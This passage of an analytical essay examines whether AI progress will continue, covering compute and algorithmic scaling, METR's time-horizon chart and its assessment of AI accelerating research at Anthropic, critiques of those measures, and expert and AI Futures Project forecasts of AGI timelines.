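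But algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Some improvements also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm would mean overestimating what new ideas could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the figures that would settle this.

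### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI does much of the research, algorithms could improve faster even while other inputs grow more slowly. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

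Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are more capable than their benchmark scores suggest.

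Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup in AI progress. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

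Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of material that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public, which is some reason to trust it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

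If the estimate holds up, progress could be faster than it was before October 2025 even if training compute stopped growing. In the earlier split, compute supplied 57% of the old pace. If Anthropic now progresses at twice that pace and compute still contributes the same amount, everything else contributes 143% of the old pace. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the old pace, everything else contributes 83%, so progress without compute growth would be modestly slower than before. Both results assume that researchers would still have enough compute for their experiments.

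### When AI research can make up for slower inputs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could speed up its own development. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce more capable systems, which would find further improvements. Many copies can work at once, day and night, as long as there is compute to run them.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, replace experiments with the work of AI researchers. Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that AI research effort grows in proportion to *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. The growth rate of *A* is then

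$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If *λ* is smaller, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and progress slows.

Now suppose that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and that researchers' work has a weight of *α* in the combination, between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, the exponent becomes *αλ* − *β*. If *β* is 1, *λ* is 1.5 and *α* is one half, the exponent falls from 0.5 without the need for experiments to −0.25 with it, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. Even then, as long as compute kept growing, AI researchers would eventually make algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with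 a fixed human staff. But AI would only multiply the effect of growth in compute and couldn't replace it. Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research suggests that this case should be taken seriously.

People's time can limit the loop too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first study of time horizons, considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on that work, and each piece of code still requires as much of it, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much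 of the extra code is worth less. One reader replied to Kwa that their company now tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research, research is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. METR's figures imply a much larger overall effect, of about 1.7 times. The models had improved by the time of METR's assessment, but the methods also differ. The earlier estimate builds up from the work of engineers, while METR started from the acceleration of AI progress and judged how much of it to credit to AI.

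METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings are good evidence about the coming year, when developers will also have more compute, but weaker evidence about the years after 2030, when AI research may have to make up for slower growth in compute.

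### Continued scaling as a forecast

AI progress depends on inputs such as compute, power and money, so a forecaster who assumes it will continue should be able to say where these will come from. Until about 2028 this is fairly easy. OpenAI's plans keep its compute growing at roughly the old rate, power isn't likely to limit training runs before about 2030, and revenue has been growing faster than costs. Catastrophes, regulation or a loss of investors' confidence could still interrupt progress, but continued scaling is a reasonable default until then.

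After that, a forecast that progress will continue at the recent pace needs its own evidence. It requires either that someone will pay for and power training runs of unprecedented size or that AI research will make up for slower growth in compute. The second possibility is much more credible than it was in 2025 because of METR's assessment and the modest compute used for recent Claude models. But the published evidence covers about a year of faster progress, mostly at one company and on well-specified tasks, and nobody yet knows whether AI research can keep up that pace while compute grows slowly.

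How much evidence a forecast needs therefore depends on its date and its threshold for AGI. Someone who counts a time horizon of one working year as AGI, and expects the recent pace to last, needs it to hold only until September 2028, when the inputs will probably still be growing. The last seven years of scaling aren't sufficient evidence that the trend will run until 2034, because spending grew during those years at a rate that can't continue that long.

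## From rising scores to general intelligence

Even if money, chips and power remain sufficient and the best public models reach a time horizon of one working year in September 2028, that alone won't make them AGI. METR's chart records success on one kind of work. A forecaster who uses it to predict when AGI will arrive also has to show that an AI with that horizon could do nearly all the other cognitive work people do.

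### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that optimists kept skipping this step. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that the earliest programs already lie on a continuous path to AI, so any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

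A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree gets closer to the moon, but it covers only about one part in 13 million of the distance, and it can't get past the top however well it climbs. A chart of the monkey's height would not show how small that fraction is or where the tree ends.

Chess programs improved for decades and reached superhuman play without producing general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

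Early success can also be a real first step. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 covered 37 metres, and 16 years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. So Dreyfus's argument doesn't show that today's AI is on the wrong path, but it does mean that proponents need evidence that whatever raises the score also produces other abilities. They have more such evidence than chess programmers did, since a single language model can write software, prove theorems and fill in a tax form.

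### What METR added in November

METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best models, so for the November update Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer, as well as some that are more open-ended. The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

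Models did worse on tests where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America describes two, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work because it needs a clear and quick signal of success. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but a researcher who picks a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice.

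Models are getting better at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This is progress in an ability that critics say models lack, but two verbal ratings don't give a rate of growth. The argument that progress will continue starts from a measured rate, and nobody has one for open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

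### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even on checkable tasks, a time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on METR's older tasks, using item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{noise}$$

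Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that AI *j* completes task *i*, *α*ⱼ is the AI's ability, *θ*ᵢ is the task's difficulty and *T*ᵢ is the time it takes a person. METR's original method assumes that *f* is a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let *f* bend, and their version better predicted results they had held back. Their curve is nearly flat over the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

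The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat stretch. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For tasks of that length, human time partly measures reading, which is easy for a language model.

Overall, human time predicted difficulty well on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating the check whenever someone extends the method to longer tasks or other fields. METR's new tasks are an obvious place to start, because forecasts of AGI rely on the longest tasks.

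### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because of the tasks behind it. METR itself lists ways in which its original tasks differ from real work: a computer scores them, nobody else is competing or cooperating, single mistakes rarely matter, and the environment changes only when the AI changes it. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly describes them as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", and in the original 2025 study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

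The best reply is that Kwa and colleagues found, in the same study, that success on the messier half of METR's tasks was rising at a similar rate. If that continues, messiness delays AI but doesn't stop it. But even the messiest of these tasks are tidy compared with most jobs, so the result can't show how far the pattern extends.

Witkin also criticizes METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR had about three successful attempts per task in its main task set, mostly from people in its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. An AI with a five-hour horizon might therefore be doing tasks that take an expert an hour or less.

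If all the task times are too long by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which is a year of progress at the recent pace or two years at the older one. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Expertise saves little time on a one-minute task but much more on a long one, so correcting the times would shrink the long horizons most and lengthen the doubling time.

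For example, suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, ten times too long for 27-hour tasks, and too long by a steadily growing factor in between. The best horizon would then be 2.7 expert hours, and it would double every 5.2 months instead of every 3.6. It would reach a working year of expert time in early 2031 instead of September 2028. Even with this large correction, horizons would still be growing exponentially.

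ErnestScribbler's November analysis tested some of Witkin's objections. Witkin had expected the small number of human attempts to create enormous uncertainty, but including that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14% and barely changed the doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is longer than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for bias from more skilled people attempting the harder tasks. That bias also weakens Witkin's case, because it would make the recorded times for long tasks too short.

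Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. As a rough measure of the effect, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by less than half when METR left out its public tasks.

The trend also seems to extend beyond software, which critics had doubted. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other benchmarks, including scientific questions, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Each result was noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing about as fast. Models have since become much better at operating computers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill.

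In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin objected that these benchmarks share METR's faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. The last point is the most serious. If scores on a dozen benchmarks rise together because developers target each one, that shows developers can improve whatever they can measure, but not that unmeasured work is improving as fast.

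### Order without distances

A more abstract objection is that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps, so scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

This affects METR's chart. If a test's tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and an AI masters one more task every four months, its score rises in a straight line while its time horizon doubles every four months. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread out in roughly this way, so steady growth in the number of tasks solved appears as exponential growth in hours. Neither the straight line nor the exponential is the true description of progress. If hours were the true measure of capability, going from Opus 4.5's five hours to Opus 4.6's twelve would have been a bigger advance than everything before it, which hardly anyone believes.

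The choice of tasks can also make AI progress seem to change pace when it hasn't. Benchmark designers aim for questions slightly beyond the current models. If they started writing sets of questions closer together in difficulty, progress would seem to speed up. The acceleration of 2024 appears in both METR's data and Epoch AI's index, but these aren't fully independent evidence if both depend on how people were building benchmarks at the time.

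Proponents can reasonably reply that the date when AI can complete 2,000-hour tasks doesn't depend on whether people count hours, doublings or tasks solved. The objection is stronger against claims about how close AI is to AGI. Nobody can say that AI is "90% of the way" there, or that a model that has passed every test up to graduate level has only a small step left.

### The odd coincidence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both worked on AI safety theory, debated that last step in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gave about a 50% chance that by 2029 AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit, which is a higher bar than AGI. Benson-Tilsen asked what could justify such confidence.

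Demski said that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 was at roughly undergraduate level in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus reached graduate level in every subject a year later. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it needn't be a coincidence, since language models learn mostly from what people have written and their abilities could easily stop improving within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

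Demski's better argument was that developers had already raised this limit twice. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have often written down. In November 2022 ChatGPT popularised training on human ratings, which is limited by people's ability to recognise a good answer, and that usually exceeds their ability to produce one. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first model that learned to reason by practising problems with checkable answers, where no human needs to know the solution. Demski expected more changes like these. He thought models might eventually reach every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge, along with whatever they could infer from patterns in it. There was some evidence that models could make such inferences, since those trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out its code.

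Benson-Tilsen doubts that any of this leads to a mind like ours. He thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and of which people have found only a few. He takes how much data models need, and how little they do with what they know, as signs that ideas are missing. He thinks a person who had memorised as much as a language model would constantly notice connections between fields. He also thinks children form most of their concepts themselves, largely working out what a chair is before attaching the word to it, whereas a model takes the concept from text.

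The two agreed that the models of the time did badly on novel problems. Demski could learn category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, from a language model as if from an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unfamiliar way. It usually assumed what it was supposed to prove when he asked for a proof of a new theorem. He suspected that training models to please people caused much of this, and that other kinds of training could fix it. He also addressed the need for data by citing the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers reached roughly GPT-2's level of language using about as much text as a person learns from. That result is encouraging, although GPT-2 was much weaker than later models.

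An audience member named Mateusz compared Demski's replies to a game of whack-a-mole, in which he addressed each shortcoming as it came up but had no reason to think the next would be the last. Demski answered that capability researchers can try as often as they like, and that AI may soon help them. Retries do make eventual success more likely, but they take time. Ten unknown shortcomings that each take a year to fix would put AGI ten years away if researchers could discover each one only after fixing the previous one, but AGI would be much closer if they could work on all ten at once.

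### How much evidence short timelines need

Benson-Tilsen mainly wanted someone to justify the inference from AI's success on familiar tasks to success on novel ones. AI performs more tasks every year, but that alone doesn't imply that it will soon perform truly novel ones. He suggested two alternative assumptions that might justify the inference. One is that AI's successes are becoming steadily more creative. The other is that AI doesn't need to be creative because it can help human researchers find what is missing.

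The gap matters because a large change in a forecast requires strong evidence. Suppose someone with broad timelines gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and later raises this to 50%. The probability left for later dates falls from 90% to 50%. The odds of arrival by the end of 2029 rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the new evidence must be nine times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it arrives later.

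Raising the probability that AGI is near from 10% to 50% means multiplying the odds by nine. Rising scores on familiar tasks can't do this alone, because they are likely whether AGI is near or far. If such fast progress had a 90% chance of happening with AGI near and a 60% chance with AGI far, seeing it would multiply the odds by only 1.5. That would raise the probability from 10% to 14%, and reaching 50% would take a further factor of six from other evidence. Someone who started at 30% would need a factor of only 2.3 to reach 50%, so two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

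Success on novel tasks would be much better evidence than rising scores on familiar ones, since Benson-Tilsen's view gives less reason to expect it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Since the debate, AI has gone from getting new theorems wrong to proving a great many. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI.

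Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions. Benson-Tilsen and Demski's shared premise that AI does badly on novel problems is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. The results also support Demski's forecast that training on checkable problems would take models beyond what people could teach them.

Other weaknesses have disappeared. Demski had mentioned that people did better than language models on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The ARC-AGI-3 result is more relevant to Benson-Tilsen's worry about how much data models need, although developers can train models on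 similar games.

He can still reply that a new proof may only combine known techniques, which is close to what Demski meant by drawing out the consequences of human knowledge. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. On this view, better evidence of creativity would be a new concept or theory that mathematicians adopt because it helps them, which is harder to train for. This defence is reasonable, but each time a new result calls for one like it, the probability that AGI is near should rise. If such results were three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is far, the person who had moved from 10% to 14% should now be at 33%.

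### Checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics may be the most favorable domain for AI because its answers are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, so their position doesn't depend on progress stopping.

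METR's evaluation-design ratings don't contradict them, because a gap can grow while both sides improve. If time horizons double every 3.6 months on checkable work and every 7 months on open-ended work, then after a year the first will be ten times as long and the second just over three times as long, so the ratio between them will have tripled. If AGI requires both kinds of work, its arrival date depends on the one that improves more slowly.

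Tests on real work give some idea of the gap between rising scores and general intelligence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well AI agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

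| Work | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks | 27-hour horizon at 50% success |
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | 98% |
| Checks on training runs at OpenAI | 79% |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | 46% |
| Complex inference coding at OpenAI | 25% |
| Epoch AI's own work | No model met the employee standard |
| Designing evaluations for METR | Staff found none useful |

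The difference between checkable and open-ended work doesn't fully explain the results. Inference code is fairly easy to check, since engineers can run it and see whether it is correct and fast, yet agents fail at most of the complex tasks. Something else about real work must also be hard for them. Large amounts of existing code and unwritten requirements are plausible explanations.

Naam's comparison between benchmarks and real work uses these internal data. He estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the start of September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's index. METR measured about the same horizon in November at only 50% success, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter. If the true 80% benchmark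 horizon was a fifth of METR's 50% horizon, or about 5.4 hours, it would be 27 and 36 times the internal figures. Those ratios are close to the 33 and 41 that Naam finds when he compares the same models.

The 80% benchmark figures are also uncertain. METR (2026) explained in January that its success curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

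Impossible requests could explain another part of the gap. Suppose 15% of what OpenAI's employees ask for is impossible, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the remaining requests to succeed 80% of the time overall. If a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's curve implies that this alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter, with no change in the agent's ability. Even after such corrections, a sizeable gap probably remains. The continuation argument depends on that gap closing, but Naam finds that it is growing.

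### AI research as a way around the gap

There is now evidence for Benson-Tilsen's other possible assumption, that AI doesn't need creativity of its own. Demski had argued that models needn't match people at everything, as long as they improve at what AI research requires. OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, which suggests that agents can be very valuable to researchers even though they fail half of their longer tasks.

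Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much effective research labour has grown, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if compute and labour matter equally, effective labour has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

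If AI made researchers ten times as fast, then by Kwa's reasoning about bottlenecks, the work it doesn't speed up, including human judgment, took at most a tenth of their time before. For a fourfold speed-up, the limit is a quarter. In either case, AI's poor judgment would not prevent it from greatly accelerating research, at least while people supply the judgment.

But the doubling in pace that METR measured was in scores on well-specified tasks. Faster research of this kind might produce better judgment, or it might mostly produce models that are even better at work a computer can check. Until developers or evaluators regularly publish a measure of open-ended work, METR's chart supports forecasts about checkable tasks much better than it supports a date for AGI.

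## What forecasters assume about a slowdown, and their record

In their forecasts to 2030 and beyond, governments have mostly described several possible rates of progress without saying how likely each one is. Forecasting groups give probabilities or dates, so their forecasts can be scored. Since early 2025, forecasts of test scores and revenue that assumed a return to the older, slower pace have mostly been too low.

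### Scenarios without probabilities

In their OECD paper of February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the paths. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five scenarios on three paths and also gives no probabilities.

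| Path | Hobbs and colleagues: AI in 2030 | Government Office for Science: AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | No such path |
| Slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Continues | Does many digital professional tasks that take people a month | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
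| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

On the OECD's "continues" path, AI still has trouble learning from experience and coping with complex real-world situations. The OECD includes AGI only as a variant of the path on which progress accelerates. Someone who accepts these definitions can therefore expect rapid progress to continue until 2030 without expecting AGI by then.

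But the OECD paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, and its labels are already out of date. It illustrates its paths with the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If that length was a fifth of METR's figure for 50% success in November 2026, it was about 5.4 hours. Five more doublings would bring it to a working month, and one doubling every ten months would be fast enough to reach that by the end of 2030. METR's long-run doubling time is seven months, so on software tasks, what the OECD called continuation in February would now be a marked slowdown.

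None of the British scenarios includes a stall in progress. The Government Office for Science expects capabilities to keep rising, and argues that even after a large slowdown developers could find gains by building AI into products in new ways. Judging by past technologies, the chance of a halt is between 1% and 4% a year, or between 4% and 15% over four years. The office wants departments to test their policies against unexpected outcomes, and a halt, though unlikely, is probable enough to be worth testing.

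### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in November 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

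The institute first presented these figures as probabilities. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute agreed to correct its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version.

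The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to call progress rapid. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens. If progress is slower, the expert expects 15% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, because the descriptions are vague. The expert should then answer 21.5%, which is 0.1 × 80% plus 0.9 × 15%. So an expert could give an answer close to the panel's 23% while thinking the chance of rapid progress is only 10%.

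The same critic objected that even the "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress. A member of the institute's team replied that panellists should choose the best match, so the slow option also covers anything slower. That is a reasonable way to run a survey, but it groups a complete halt with a mild slowdown, so nobody can tell from the 28% how likely the experts thought a halt was.

Wording has had even larger effects on questions about AGI itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for AGI was 2047 if AGI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 if it meant machines that could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of AGI by a given year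 or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

The panel's answers at least show how little experts agree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far below what the heads of AI companies were predicting. These answers date from 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's updated forecasts of AGI and of time horizons.

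### How the AI Futures Project builds in a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's model includes both continuation and a slowdown. It begins by extending METR's trend exponentially until the time horizon reaches a level that the forecaster thinks would be enough to automate coding. It then adjusts the trend in three ways:

- Growth in compute, data and the number of researchers may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. This bends the trend downwards.
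- AI speeds up AI research, which bends the trend upwards.
- Each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before. The forecasters expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, and the horizon would then be infinite, which no exponential ever reaches.

The forecaster gives a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, producing a spread of dates. After coding, the model covers "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In some simulations, AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, and AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until developers get more compute.

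This is better than assuming or denying that progress will continue, because anyone who disagrees can change a particular number and see how the date changes. But the project says that data support only some of the numbers and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median date for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after 2085.

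### Later, then earlier

The project's published dates have moved by several years, both earlier and later. They also refer to different milestones, and automating a company's coding is easier than replacing its researchers.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 (new model) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
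| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Many readers took this for the team's central estimate, so in November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median is later than its most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

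According to the project, its dates moved later in December 2025 more because of a change in its model than because of new evidence about AI. The new version predicted that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. By April, new evidence pointed to earlier dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their estimates of how long a time horizon takes to double, and they noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

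In the November update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task, a higher bar than AGI, would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

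When a model assigns a probability below 4% to something that then seems to have happened, forecasters can doubt the model or the measurement. Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model, and offered several possible explanations without settling on one. There is also reason to doubt the measurement. METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up went as low as a factor of 1.3. If that figure were right and AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2.

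Simpler methods gave similar dates. Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Most of the evidence comes from one company, which makes the agreement less impressive.

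All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. In August, Lifland and colleagues made it a rule to forecast as if AI developers would move as fast as technically feasible, because some of them had been assuming this and others hadn't. A forecast of when the milestone will actually arrive must also account for the chance of a pause. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a pause, and a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, should forecast a 60% chance overall.

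### Two forecasters who followed the trend

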